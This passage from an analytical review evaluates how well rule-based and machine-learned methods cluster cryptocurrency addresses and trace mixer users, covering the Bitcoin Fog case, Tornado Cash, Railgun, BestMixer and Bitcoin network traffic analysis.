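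Judge Randolph Moss admitted the testimony and explained why in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He agreed with the defence that not all of the heuristics had been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not centrally collect an error rate. But he found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative". To be admitted, the testimony had to be more likely than not sound and helpful, and the defence could still challenge Reactor before the jury.

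Moss also relied on how widely police forces and financial institutions use Chainalysis, an argument that Fortune (2024) said "seemed circular". He had a legal reason to consider this, because general acceptance is one of the *Daubert* factors. But wide use is weak evidence of accuracy, since a customer may use a label for years without finding out whether it was right. Better support came from another rival's software, which produced similar but slightly different clusters.

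Results that Lubbertsen and colleagues published more than a year later broadly support Moss's view that the labels are conservative. BestMixer, the only mixer in their test, had the fewest false positives and by far the most missing addresses. But they did not test the Bitcoin Fog cluster, so its error rate remains unknown.

The jury convicted Sterlingov on March 12, 2024. The appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The ruling may provide little evidence about the reliability of clustering, because at the hearing in May the judges examined a different method, in which an FBI investigator inferred from overlapping IP addresses that several accounts had the same user (index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory*).

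Even a perfectly accurate cluster of Bitcoin Fog's addresses would not have shown who ran the mixer, so the prosecution also used forum posts, IP analysis, material found in Sterlingov's possession and traditional tracing of individual payments.

### Unfamiliar services and private people

Some critics doubt that the results for the three seized services would hold elsewhere. In MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), a reposted essay, contributors to a court brief against such tools point out that tracing companies already knew these services well. The companies may have adjusted their rules to fit them, so a service that nobody has investigated would be a harder and more realistic test. The BestMixer result weakens this objection, because a company that had fitted its rules to the seized records is unlikely to have missed three quarters of the addresses. The objection is more persuasive for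 Wall Street Market, where coverage was 95 percent.

The critics ran their own test on Tornado Cash, an Ethereum mixer that holds users' deposits in shared pools. They rewrote its records in the form of CoinJoins, turning ten deposits followed by ten withdrawals into one transaction with ten inputs and ten outputs. Then they applied the multi-input rule. In each of the ten pools, the rule wrongly assigned at least 7 percent of the users' addresses to the mixer and missed at least 18 percent of the mixer's own. In four pools, both error rates exceeded the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

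These numbers are weak evidence about Chainalysis, because the critics concede that they chose a case in which the rule's main assumption is false, and they tested the rule without the filters that analysts use to remove CoinJoins. But the critics are right that an investigator can't tell in advance whether an unknown service resembles the ones in the published test.

The three cases that Lubbertsen and colleagues tested were all services, so their results are even weaker evidence about private individuals. A darknet market makes thousands of payments with the same software, which gives an analyst a pattern to find, and it accepts money from strangers, including undercover police. A tracing company has little reason to write a rule for the wallet of someone who makes a dozen payments a year.

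Service labels can still expose private people indirectly. If an address paid Hansa Market and had earlier received coins from an exchange, police can ask the exchange for the customer's name. The 99.85 percent precision applies only to the label "Hansa Market", not to the investigator's later decision about whether the exchange's customer and the market's customer are the same person.

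## Learned clustering compared with the rules on the same labels

Tracing companies improve on the multi-input rule partly by using evidence from outside the ledger. Academic researchers have instead trained models on the same transactions that the rules use. In 2021, Möser and Narayanan used a random forest to recognize change outputs. In September 2026, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis used a graph neural network to split clusters that the rules had wrongly merged. Each team scored its model and the hand-written rules on the same labels.

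### Learning which output is the change

For *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan needed many transactions whose change output was known, and they found them by looking at what the payer did later. In the earlier example, Alice spent from addresses A and B, and her change went to D. If she spends from D and A together a year later, the multi-input rule puts D in the same cluster as A. D must then have been the change address in the first payment.

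By June 2021, the ledger contained 53.41 million transactions with two outputs whose change had been revealed in this way. Möser and Narayanan discarded about a third of them, leaving 35.26 million. Some of the discarded cases were doubtful, but in most of them an observer could have recognized the change address when the payment was made, so a test on them would have been too easy. The betting site Satoshi Dice, for instance, had used only 50 change addresses for 5.77 million transactions.

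Möser and Narayanan then tried 26 hand-written rules on this set. Nine use features of the transaction itself, such as whether one amount is rounder than the other. The other 17 compare its technical settings with those of the transactions that later spend the outputs, an idea that Kappos and colleagues also used. Most rules found 10 to 30 percent of the change outputs. Among the rules that mislabeled only about 0.1 percent of payments as change, the best found 14 percent of the change outputs.

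The rules identify change outputs better in combination than individually. The simplest combination is a vote, which accepts an output as change if it leads the other by a fixed number of votes. With the margin set to keep the false-positive rate at 0.06 percent, the vote found about 39 percent of the change outputs. The random forest found 82 percent at the same rate. Möser and Narayanan trained the forest on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. They kept each multi-input cluster entirely in one part so that the forest couldn't score well just by recognizing a service from the training data.

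The vote gives each rule the same weight throughout Bitcoin's history, although the rules' usefulness has changed. Round amounts became less common, while new wallet features made the technical settings more distinctive. A forest can learn to give a clue more weight in 2019 than in 2013. But it also received nine facts that the vote did not use, including the date, the fee and the number of inputs, so better weighting may not explain the whole gain.

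The type of model seems to matter less. In a first comparison, logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted clues, had a 99.3 percent chance of ranking a random change output above a random payment. The forest had 99.8 percent and the vote 94 percent. (This measure says little about the very low false-positive rates that clustering requires, where the forest's lead could be larger.)

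The labels cover only people who later revealed their change by spending it together with money from an older address. In the labelled set, 39 percent of transactions had three or more inputs, compared with 8 percent of the transactions whose change was still unknown. The labels also inherit the multi-input rule's mistakes. If the rule has wrongly merged a customer with a shop, the customer's payment to the shop is labelled as change, and the forest is marked correct when it agrees.

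Möser and Narayanan tested the random forest on ransomware payments and on transactions between services that WalletExplorer had named, and it ranked the outputs well on both. But clustering had helped to produce both sets of labels, so neither test was fully independent.

### Using predicted payments to block merges

Möser and Narayanan next used the forest to enlarge clusters across the whole ledger. They ran it on about 300 million transactions whose change was unknown and accepted an output as change only if the forest gave it a probability above 99 percent. This yielded 155.56 million change outputs. The false-positive rate at this threshold was 0.044 percent, which would still produce roughly 130,000 wrong links over 300 million transactions.

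These were enough to cause a cluster collapse, in which one cluster grew to 223.9 million addresses and absorbed 113 of the 273 labelled services. The 2013 rule of Meiklejohn and colleagues, applied without manual corrections, put 177 labelled services into one cluster. On this measure, the forest alone was only moderately better than that eight-year-old rule.

Möser and Narayanan solved most of the problem by using the predictions in a second way. They blocked the merging of two clusters if the forest gave a probability of at least 99 percent that one had paid the other, since people don't normally make such payments to themselves. For example, customers of two large exchanges pay each other every day. A single misread change output would merge the exchanges, but the forest will also have identified many ordinary payments between them, and these prevent the merge.

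This veto blocked 413,608 merges and left seven cases in which two labelled services were merged. When the researchers accepted less certain change outputs, the number of such cases rose to 12 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and to 60 at 1 percent. The veto is a hand-written rule, but it needs the forest's predictions to work at this scale. The check covers only labelled services, so it would not reveal a merger of two private users.

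### A network that compares addresses by their surroundings

The forest evaluates one transaction at a time. In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis instead compare the addresses within a cluster and look for groups among them that don't seem to belong together.

The method represents part of the ledger as a graph, with addresses as nodes and transfers as edges. Each address starts with a short list of numbers, such as how many payments it has made, when it was first active, and the largest amount it has sent. The network turns these into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, in two rounds. In each round, it combines each address's numbers with those of a sample of its trading partners, and it learns how much weight to give each partner. After the second round, the embedding also reflects the partners'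 partners.

Hand-written rules supply the training labels. The program picks an address $x$, another address $x^+$ from the same rule-made cluster, and four addresses $x_1^-,\dots,x_4^-$ from other clusters. It measures the similarity $s$ of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The contrastive loss for this sample is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{4}e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

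The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when $x$ is much more similar to the address from its own cluster than to the other four. If all five are equally similar to $x$, the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is about 1.6. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the fraction. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which moves addresses from the same cluster closer together and addresses from different clusters further apart.

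The program next builds a merge tree, or dendrogram, from the addresses in a cluster. Each address starts as its own group. The program repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains, and it records the distance of each join. The distance between two addresses is 1 minus their similarity, and the distance between two groups is the average over all pairs with one address from each group.

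Cutting the tree at a chosen height undoes every join above it. In one of the researchers' example clusters, the last two groups joined at a distance of 0.45, well above the cut, so the proposed split separates them.

The program chooses the height using the silhouette score, which needs no information about true owners. For each address, it calculates the average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group and the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group. The score is $b-a$ divided by the larger of the two. An address with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.4$ scores 0.75, so it fits its group well. The program finds the height with the best average score for each cluster. It then averages these heights, giving larger clusters more weight, and uses that single height everywhere.

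In the hybrid version, the program builds a tree inside each cluster made by the rules, so it can split those clusters but never join them. Another version, here called the network alone, uses the rules for training but forms its own clusters.

### Scores that measure agreement with the rules

Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis first tested whether the network alone could reproduce the rules' clusters in a week of transactions left out of its training. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means identical clusters, the standard version scored 0.637 and an untrained network with random weights scored 0.557. Training therefore added a modest 0.08, and most of the agreement came from the addresses' numerical features and their position in the graph.

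Researchers can use this kind of score to choose between network designs, but not to show that a network is better than the rules, because the rules would score a perfect 1 even where they were wrong. For example, if two flatmates once split a bill and the multi-input rule merged their addresses, a network that correctly separated them would lose points.

A model trained on faulty labels can still be more accurate than those labels. If the rules are right more often than wrong, the network may learn what addresses with a common owner usually look like and then classify exceptions differently from the rules. The embeddings give some support for this, because addresses that share an owner according to labels not used in training tended to be closer together than addresses with different owners. However, the separation was much clearer for pairs defined by the rules.

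### The test on named services

To check the disagreements, the researchers needed labels from another source. They used about 100,000 addresses from *Bitcoin Research with a Transaction Graph Dataset* (Schnoering and Vazirgiannis, 2024). Most came from the forum BitcoinTalk, where customers often quote an address when they complain that a deposit hasn't arrived. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini matched addresses to the services named in the posts.

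The labels are not completely independent of the rules. When a forum post led to a withdrawal from a service, Schnoering and Vazirgiannis assumed that every address funding that transaction belonged to the service. That assumption is the multi-input rule, so the test favours the rules in such cases. They also warn that posts may contain false statements and that the language model may misread short ones.

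The 2026 test excluded individuals, who accounted for 61 percent of the labels. The researchers may have left them out because many came from forum profiles and were labeled only "individual". The results below therefore cover services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, and other organizations, such as ransomware groups. They don't directly show how well the network would group a private person's addresses.

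Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis sampled 500 transactions that each involved at least two labelled addresses, and took up to five pairs of addresses from each. The rules and the models classified each pair as having the same owner or different owners. The first five rows of the table give the published results, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Rules | Random forest | Network alone | Hybrid |
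|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same owner, linked (% of all pairs) | 42.6 | 41.2 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Different owners, linked | 22.7 | 22.4 | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| Same owner, kept apart | 15.8 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Different owners, kept apart | 18.9 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 32.8 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 59.2 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 67.6 |
| Precision (%) | 65 | 65 | 69 | 79 |
| Recall (%) | 73 | 70 | 65 | 56 |
| F1 for same-owner pairs | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
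| F1 for different-owner pairs | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Precision, the share of linked pairs that had the same owner, rose from 65 percent with the rules (42.6 out of 65.3) to 79 percent with the hybrid (32.9 out of 41.7). Recall, the share of same-owner pairs that were linked, fell from 73 percent (42.6 out of 58.4) to 56 percent (32.9 out of 58.4).

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of different-owner pairs that the method kept apart. The hybrid raised that share from 45 to 79 percent, so its balanced accuracy rose even though its recall fell.

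The researchers also report that macro-F1 rose from 59.2 to 65.7 percent. F1 combines precision and recall in one number and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages the usual F1, for same-owner pairs, with a second F1 for different-owner pairs. The same-owner F1 fell slightly, because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision. The entire gain in macro-F1 therefore came from identifying different-owner pairs, where the rules scored a poor 0.50 and the hybrid scored 0.66.

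The hybrid can only split clusters, so it can only remove links that the rules made. For every 100 pairs tested, it removed 23.6 links, of which 13.9 were wrong and 9.7 were correct. About 35 percent of the rules' links were wrong, so links removed at random would have been wrong about 35 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the hybrid. The network had clearly learned something about ownership, but because two in five of the links it removed were correct, the share of pairs judged correctly rose by only about four percentage points, from 61.5 to 65.7 percent.

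An investigator who wants to name the service behind an address would probably accept this tradeoff, since a false link can lead to the wrong company. But anyone trying to collect all of a target's payments would lose almost a quarter of the correct links that the rules found.

The test doesn't show how much recall the network would gain or lose at the rules' precision. It also includes only one version of the rules, and a stricter version might have raised precision without any learning. The rules behind the training labels come from *Assessing the Efficacy of Heuristic-Based Address Clustering for Bitcoin* (Schnoering, Porthaux and Vazirgiannis, 2024). In that study, the multi-input rule alone roughly halved the number of entities on the ledger, and combining it with three change rules reduced the number by 70 percent. Schnoering and colleagues wrote that, for lack of ground truth, the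 choice of a rule relies primarily on "conviction". A comparison with the multi-input rule alone would have shown whether dropping the change rules achieves much of the same improvement.

Möser and Narayanan had not published their code, so the 2026 researchers rebuilt the random forest and trained it on 30,000 of the original transactions. It identified the change correctly in 99.43 percent of held-out cases, but its balanced accuracy on the named services was only 57.6 percent. The two tasks differ, since the forest only adds addresses to clusters that the multi-input rule has already made and can't undo that rule's mistakes. The description of the rebuilt version also doesn't mention the veto on merges between payer and payee. The result is therefore weak evidence against the full 2021 method, but it illustrates that a near-perfect score on rule-made labels guarantees little about accuracy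 on real owners.

The precision figures would not hold in a search of the whole ledger, because about 58 percent of the tested pairs had the same owner, while almost no two addresses picked at random do. The methods also operated on small graphs around each transaction, so the rules' 65 percent cannot be compared with the 36 percent that Müller and colleagues measured on full clusters.

The gain also depends on how the program measures the distance between groups and chooses the height at which to cut the tree. Other choices gave the hybrid a balanced accuracy between 59.2 and 62.9 percent, and the worst did no better than the rules. The published margins of error, mostly around one percentage point, reflect only the variation between samples of pairs and would probably be larger for a new set of transactions.

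### CoinJoins as a test of clustering

The second test used CoinJoins, which are designed to defeat the multi-input rule. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis took 100 transactions from each of five CoinJoin designs and counted how often each method kept two input addresses apart. The rules scored zero, which was inevitable because the researchers ran them without any safeguard against CoinJoins.

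The best version of the network alone kept 45.8 percent of the pairs apart, compared with only 14.0 percent for the hybrid that had done best on the named services. The network tends to place addresses close together if they have similar surroundings, and the inputs of a CoinJoin share a transaction and many trading partners. Their embeddings looked more like those of addresses with a common owner than those of typical addresses with different owners.

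The researchers then retrained the network with a penalty for placing CoinJoin inputs close together, using 1,000 separate examples. The hybrid's score rose from 14.0 to 51.5 percent, and the best score for the network alone rose to 63.4 percent. This shows that the network can learn an exception when given labelled examples of it. The test can't show whether the penalty also broke up correct clusters, because it contains no pairs that should be linked. A program that left every address by itself would score 100 percent. The published results for named services don't show this either, because they come from the network without the penalty.

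Some of the labels are doubtful. The researchers chose the transactions using detection rules from *Heuristics for Detecting CoinJoin Transactions on the Bitcoin Blockchain* (Schnoering and Vazirgiannis, 2023). In some of these CoinJoin designs, one participant can contribute several inputs, so two inputs to the same transaction can have the same owner.

One of the five designs, Wasabi 2.0, came out in June 2022, but the test covers transactions only up to September 2021. If the stated period is right, the 100 transactions labeled Wasabi 2.0 must be mislabeled. Schnoering and Vazirgiannis had already noticed that their rule for Wasabi 2.0 matched transactions from before its release. Some of the 100 may be large payments by a single company, in which case keeping their inputs apart would be a mistake that the test counts as a success.

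A multi-input rule that skips any transaction recognized as a CoinJoin would have been a much stronger baseline than the unprotected rules. Schnoering and colleagues had already published such a rule. It used the same detection rules that later selected the 500 test cases, so it would have recognized practically all of them and not used them to merge addresses. It also reduced clustering only slightly, leaving about 6 million more clusters than the plain rule across 874 million addresses.

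Better evidence on detection comes from lists kept by the services that coordinate CoinJoins. *Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025) reports that improved hand-written rules perfectly matched the known transactions of one design, Whirlpool, and almost perfectly matched those of Wasabi. An older detector in the same software had misclassified many of the newer CoinJoins. The improved rules still needed adjusting when Wasabi's main coordinator stopped in 2024 and smaller ones took over. The researchers lowered the minimum number of inputs from 50 to 20, which produced more false matches, and then added checks to remove them.

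## Learned models for Ethereum accounts, mixers and network traffic

Ethereum has no equivalent of Bitcoin's multi-input rule, so machine learning could add more there. Researchers have concentrated on linking accounts that belong to the same person and matching mixer withdrawals to their deposits.

### Finding a person's second account

Testing the first problem requires pairs of accounts known to share an owner. In *Blockchain is Watching You*, Béres and colleagues took such pairs from the Ethereum Name Service, where people register readable names for their accounts. Two accounts tied to the same name probably belong to one person, although an owner can sell a name. They then compared eleven learned methods that give each account an embedding based on who pays whom. A person's two accounts should get similar embeddings if, for instance, both trade with the same few friends.

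In *BERT4ETH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used pairs from that study to test a model that processes an account's payments in order. It is trained much like BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence. Training hides 80 percent of the accounts that a user traded with, and the model predicts them from the rest. BERT hides only 15 percent of the words, but that rate would make the task too easy on Ethereum, where almost half of all payments go to the same receiver as the sender's previous payment. After training, the program compares accounts by their embeddings.

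The test used 288 pairs. For each pair, the program took one account and ranked 595,373 candidates by similarity to it. The table shows how often the account's true partner came near the top.

| Method | Ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 | In the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff2Vec, among the best methods of Béres and colleagues | 3.8% | 9.0% | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| Trans2Vec, built to detect phishing | 6.6% | 11.5% | 19.4% | 24.7% |
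| GraphSAGE, a graph neural network | 5.9% | 12.9% | 26.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT4ETH, basic version | 16.3% | 32.6% | 47.9% | 65.3% |
| BERT4ETH, best version | 20.1% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 68.8% |

The best version, which also analyses incoming and outgoing payments separately, ranked the right account first for 58 of the 288 pairs, compared with 19 for the best older method. A random guess would be right about once in 600,000 attempts, so all these methods extract information from the ledger.

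Much of the gain came from how the model treats popular addresses. Two strangers can look alike because both use the same large exchange, so Hu and colleagues added two training steps that make such shared contacts count for less. When they removed one step from the basic version, the share of partners ranked first fell from 16.3 to 4.5 percent. Removing the other reduced it to 0.7 percent, below every older method in the comparison. A hand-written rule could apply the same idea by counting the contacts two accounts share and giving rare ones more weight. The comparison includes no such rule, so it shows a gain only over other learned methods.

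The accounts in this test were also unusually active. Those in the name-service data averaged about 615 transactions each, compared with 19 for the ordinary accounts that made up nearly all of the candidates. A long history gives a model more data, and it may also make the true partner easier to distinguish from candidates that are mostly much less active. A person's two accounts would probably be much harder to match if each had only a dozen transactions.

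Every account that the program looked up also had a partner in the list. An investigator usually doesn't know whether a suspect has a second account. The program returns the most similar account even when there is no partner to find, and the test can't show how often it would then point to a stranger. The candidates were only a sample of Ethereum's accounts, so a full search would be harder.

Some papers use "de-anonymization" for a different task. *Know Your Account* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a program that sorts accounts into six types by payment history, and reports improvements of 5 to 13 percent over similar programs. *KGBERT4Eth* (Jia, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of payment sequences with a graph of who paid whom, and reports gains of 6 to 26 points in F1 on four "de-anonymization" datasets. These F1 scores don't measure how often the model would pick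 a person's second account out of 600,000, so they can't be compared with the results in the table.

### How a mixer hides a link

Tornado Cash, the largest mixer on Ethereum, keeps its users' money in pools that each accept only one fixed amount, such as 1 ether. When Alice deposits 1 ether, her software creates a secret number and publishes a scrambled version of it, from which nobody can work out the original. To withdraw 1 ether later to a different account, she publishes a mathematical proof that she knows the secret number behind one of the recorded deposits, without revealing which one.

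Anyone can see Alice's deposit and her withdrawal on the ledger. But if 500 people each put 1 ether into the pool before she withdrew, any of those 500 deposits could be the source of her withdrawal, so her anonymity set has 500 members. A new account has no ether to pay the fee for a withdrawal, so Tornado Cash lets a third party, called a relayer, submit the transaction and keep a small part of the withdrawn ether.

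BestMixer, the Bitcoin mixer whose seized records were used to test commercial labels, required customers to trust its operator more. They sent it their coins and listed the addresses where they wanted to be paid, so the operator and anyone who obtained the records could link every deposit to its payouts.

Researchers who trace Tornado Cash don't break its cryptography. They look for users whose behaviour gives them away.

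### What simple rules find in Tornado Cash

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, applied three rules to all deposits and withdrawals up to August 2024 on Ethereum and two similar networks, Polygon and BNB Smart Chain. One rule links a withdrawal to a deposit if both used the same address. Another links them if the two addresses ever paid each other directly. Together, these two rules traced between 5.1 and 12.6 percent of withdrawals, depending on the network. (The counts for the individual pools add up to slightly more, about 6 to 14 percent.)

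Address reuse is strong evidence of common ownership, since whoever made the withdrawal chose an address that had already made a deposit. Surprisingly, it was most common in Ethereum's largest pool, where each deposit is 100 ether and 13 percent of withdrawals went to such an address. Some of these users may not have been trying to hide, because Tornado Cash for a time paid people to leave money in its pools, and someone who only wanted that reward had no reason to use a new address.

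A direct payment is weaker evidence, because people also pay friends and business partners who happen to use the same mixer. Cristodaro and colleagues counted payments between randomly chosen addresses and concluded that payments between depositors and withdrawers were too common to be due to chance. This result supports the rule in general, but it doesn't show how many of the linked pairs have a single owner.

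The last rule uses only timing. It takes the deposits and withdrawals that the other rules left unexplained and pairs each deposit with the next withdrawal shortly afterwards. It raised the share of linked withdrawals by another 15 to 22 percentage points, to 34.7 percent on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1 percent on BNB Smart Chain.

These extra links deserve little confidence. Suppose Alice makes a deposit at noon, and a minute later Bob withdraws money he deposited last week. The rule wrongly pairs Alice with Bob. In a busy pool it will find many such pairs even if nobody withdraws soon after depositing. The study's abstract says that statistical tests support the timing matches, but the test it describes covers only direct payments, and the discussion calls the timing rule "speculative". A simple check would have been to run the rule on withdrawals already linked by address reuse and count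 how often it chose the right deposit.

The study's total of $2.3 billion in traced withdrawals includes the timing matches. Address reuse on Ethereum alone accounts for more than $1.1 billion of it.

### Learned models for the same problem

Hu and colleagues also tested BERT4ETH on 182 pairs of Tornado Cash accounts. The program was given the account that made a withdrawal and had to find the one that had made the deposit. The candidates were accounts that had deposited into the same mixer before the withdrawal, on average 405 for the 0.1-ether pool and 264 for the 1-ether pool. The best version ranked the right account first in 52 percent of cases for the 0.1-ether pool and 54 percent for the 1-ether pool. GraphSAGE, the strongest of the older methods, reached 30 and 35 percent.

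This is closer to a real investigation than the search for second accounts, because the true source of a withdrawal must be among the earlier deposits. But the pools have grown. By August 2024, the 0.1-ether pool had received 31,864 deposits, so a recent withdrawal has far more possible sources than the withdrawals in the test had.

The labels are also a problem. Nobody outside Tornado Cash has a list of true pairs, so researchers rely on pairs that rules have found through users' mistakes. As with the rule-made labels for Bitcoin, a model may score well by rediscovering the rules. For example, if two accounts were labelled a pair because one paid the other, and that payment is still in the data, the model can match them using an easy clue that a careful user wouldn't leave.

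Che, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Account on Ethereum Mixing Service via Domain-Invariant feature learning*, tried to overcome the shortage of labels by first training a model on a related task. The model, StealthLink, learns to distinguish malicious accounts from ordinary ones using about 54,000 Bitcoin addresses, then adapts to Tornado Cash using a small number of known pairs. The researchers had 291 pairs from two earlier studies, which they say used rules. They compared StealthLink with MixBroker, a graph neural network from 2024, and with two hand-written rules. One rule links deposits and withdrawals that have the same unusual fee rate. The other links people who used several pools in the same pattern.

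| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on several pools | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Rule based on fee rates | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| MixBroker | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| StealthLink | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(The study labels the first column "accuracy", but the F1 scores make sense only if it is precision.)

The rules have much lower F1 scores than StealthLink only because they find few pairs. When they do link two accounts, they are nearly always right. The comparison also favors StealthLink because Che and colleagues tested two rules from a different study, not the rules that produced the 291 labels, which would have found all 291 by definition.

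StealthLink's near-perfect precision depends on how few false pairs were in the test. Researchers in this field typically create false pairs by shuffling the true ones, which gives equal numbers of each. With that balance, a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.991 mean that the model wrongly accepts about 1.7 percent of false pairs. Che and colleagues collected 30,823 addresses that had made deposits. At that rate, comparing a single withdrawal with all of them would produce about 520 wrong matches alongside the right one. Even if half of the deposits came too late to be the source, about 260 wrong matches would remain.

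The researchers did test the model with more false pairs, and report that F1 falls from 0.94 with five false pairs per true pair to 0.81 with twenty-five. But the last row of their results table has the same scores and margins of error as a row in another table, for a model trained on a single example. Other rows also repeat margins of error from that second table. At least some of these numbers are probably copying mistakes, so they are poor evidence of how the model would perform with a realistic number of candidates.

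Tu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HiLoMix*, assembled a larger set of 4,074 pairs from data up to January 2025. They too took their labels from published rules, and they acknowledge that some must be wrong. During training, their program gives less weight to labels that don't fit the patterns it has found elsewhere, and it can reverse a label if two networks both predict with high confidence that it is wrong. HiLoMix scored an F1 of 0.838, compared with 0.793 for MixBroker. The comparison did not include a rule-based method.

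HiLoMix combines two graph neural networks with three simpler models, including a random forest. All of them use 197 hand-designed features of each account, such as when it used the mixer and what fees it paid. When Tu and colleagues removed the graph networks, the simpler models still scored 0.808, better than MixBroker. The graph networks alone scored only 0.739. Most of the result therefore seems to come from well-chosen features, and the graph networks add about 0.03. Some of those features concern fees, which the labelling rules also used, so part of the score may again reflect the rules.

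The researchers also tested whether the model could find the true partner in a list with 50 false ones, which is closer to what an investigator needs. HiLoMix placed the true partner in the top three 52 percent of the time and in the top ten 80 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 20 percent for random ordering. MixBroker, despite its good F1, placed the true partner in the top three only 6 percent of the time, no better than chance. A model can evidently distinguish typical true pairs from typical false ones well and still be of little use for identifying one account.

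Fifty-one is also a small number of candidates, so the top ten is roughly the top fifth. If HiLoMix did equally well with 10,000 candidates, the true partner would be in the top 2,000 in 80 percent of cases.

None of these tests measures how well a model would trace people who avoided the mistakes that the labelling rules look for. The rules of Cristodaro and colleagues left about 65 percent of Ethereum's withdrawals unexplained, even counting the doubtful timing matches. A learned model would be most valuable for those withdrawals, but researchers have no labels for them.

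### A test on BestMixer's real customers

The BestMixer records avoid this problem because they show which deposits and payouts belonged together, whether or not the customer was careful. *Beyond the Blend* (de Haan, 2025), a master's thesis written with the Dutch financial crime police, used them to study 25,680 orders. The records came from a court-approved wiretap on the mixer's website and from the mixer's own transaction log.

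In the thesis, De Haan studied whether the way money arrives at the mixer helps to predict what happens to it afterwards, but did not try to find the address that received a customer's money. For each order, a program made one map of the payments that led up to the deposit over the previous 60 days and another of the payments in the 60 days after the payout. A neural network reduced each map to eight numbers, and a standard clustering method then grouped maps with similar patterns.

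The payouts fell into three groups. Some customers split the money into many small payments, some moved large sums through a few closely connected wallets, and some cashed out with little further movement. De Haan added two more classes, for payouts that went straight to a known service and for money that didn't move within 60 days. The thesis leaves out customers who had paid the mixer directly from an exchange or another large service, because the maps of such services would have been too large to manage.

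Two tree-based models, including a random forest, then predicted the payout class from the deposit side. Together they were right for 48 percent of the 3,693 test orders. Always choosing the largest class would have been right about 27 percent of the time. Because the classes differ in size, this is a fairer baseline than De Haan's 20 percent, which is for random guessing among five classes.

De Haan proposes that investigators use the prediction to discard payouts that belong to the wrong class. An investigator with 100 possible payouts, spread over the classes like those in the test, would keep about 24 on average. Each of these would be about twice as likely to be correct as before, but the right payout would be among them in only 48 percent of cases. Investigators would also have to wait until 60 days after the payouts to classify them.

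Even this modest gain may not all come from the learned analysis of payment patterns. The size of the deposit was the most useful single input, which makes sense because someone who deposits a large sum gets a large sum back. A prediction based on the amount alone would have shown how much the payment maps contributed. Repeat customers may also account for some of the gain, because De Haan split the data by order, so different orders from the same person could appear in both training and testing.

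### Amounts that give users away in Railgun

Tornado Cash's fixed amounts prevent an observer from matching a deposit of 3.7 ether with a withdrawal of the same size. Railgun, a newer privacy system on Ethereum, gives up this protection so that users can deposit and withdraw any amount. Users can also pay each other inside the pool without revealing the sum.

*A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues, 2026) found that hand-written rules linked 17.65 percent of Railgun withdrawals to a single deposit each. The rules use public information such as timing, reused addresses, earlier payments between users and distinctive digits in the amounts.

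For the remaining withdrawals, a search for amounts that add up can still make some deposits more likely than others. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that deposit $i$ was the source. If 1,024 deposits are equally likely, $H$ is 10 bits, and each bit lost halves the number of equally likely candidates. Matching amounts cost the median withdrawal 3.42 bits. In this example, that would leave about as much uncertainty as 96 equally likely deposits.

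As with Tornado Cash, the true links are unknown. With many deposits, some combinations will add up to a given withdrawal by coincidence, so anonymity is lost only to the extent that the estimated probabilities are right. The rules also link only addresses, and Huseynov and colleagues did not try to identify the people behind them.

### Watching payments enter the Bitcoin network

A payment can also reveal its sender before it reaches the ledger. Bitcoin payments spread through a network of computers called nodes, which pass new payments on to their neighbours. An observer who knew where a payment started would have an IP address to investigate. Early attackers assumed that the first node to pass on a payment had created it. Bitcoin's developers responded by adding random delays, which make that guess much less reliable.

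In *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) instead use a node's tendency to announce its own payments to more of its neighbours than it does payments it merely forwards. To observe this, the attacker has to run computers that take up a substantial share of the target node's incoming connections. The target must also accept connections from strangers at a public IP address.

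The attacker doesn't know which payments started at the target, so the program has no true labels to learn from. Instead, it runs three methods for detecting unusual behaviour and treats the payments that all three flag as likely to be the target's own. It then trains a classifier on these provisional labels, which is why the researchers call the method semi-supervised.

The method's F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, depending on how many of the target's connections the attacker controlled. When the attacker controlled a quarter of them, the method did about 1.25 times as well as an earlier learned method by Apostolaki and colleagues. Adding ledger information about which payments seemed to share an owner raised that ratio to 1.6.

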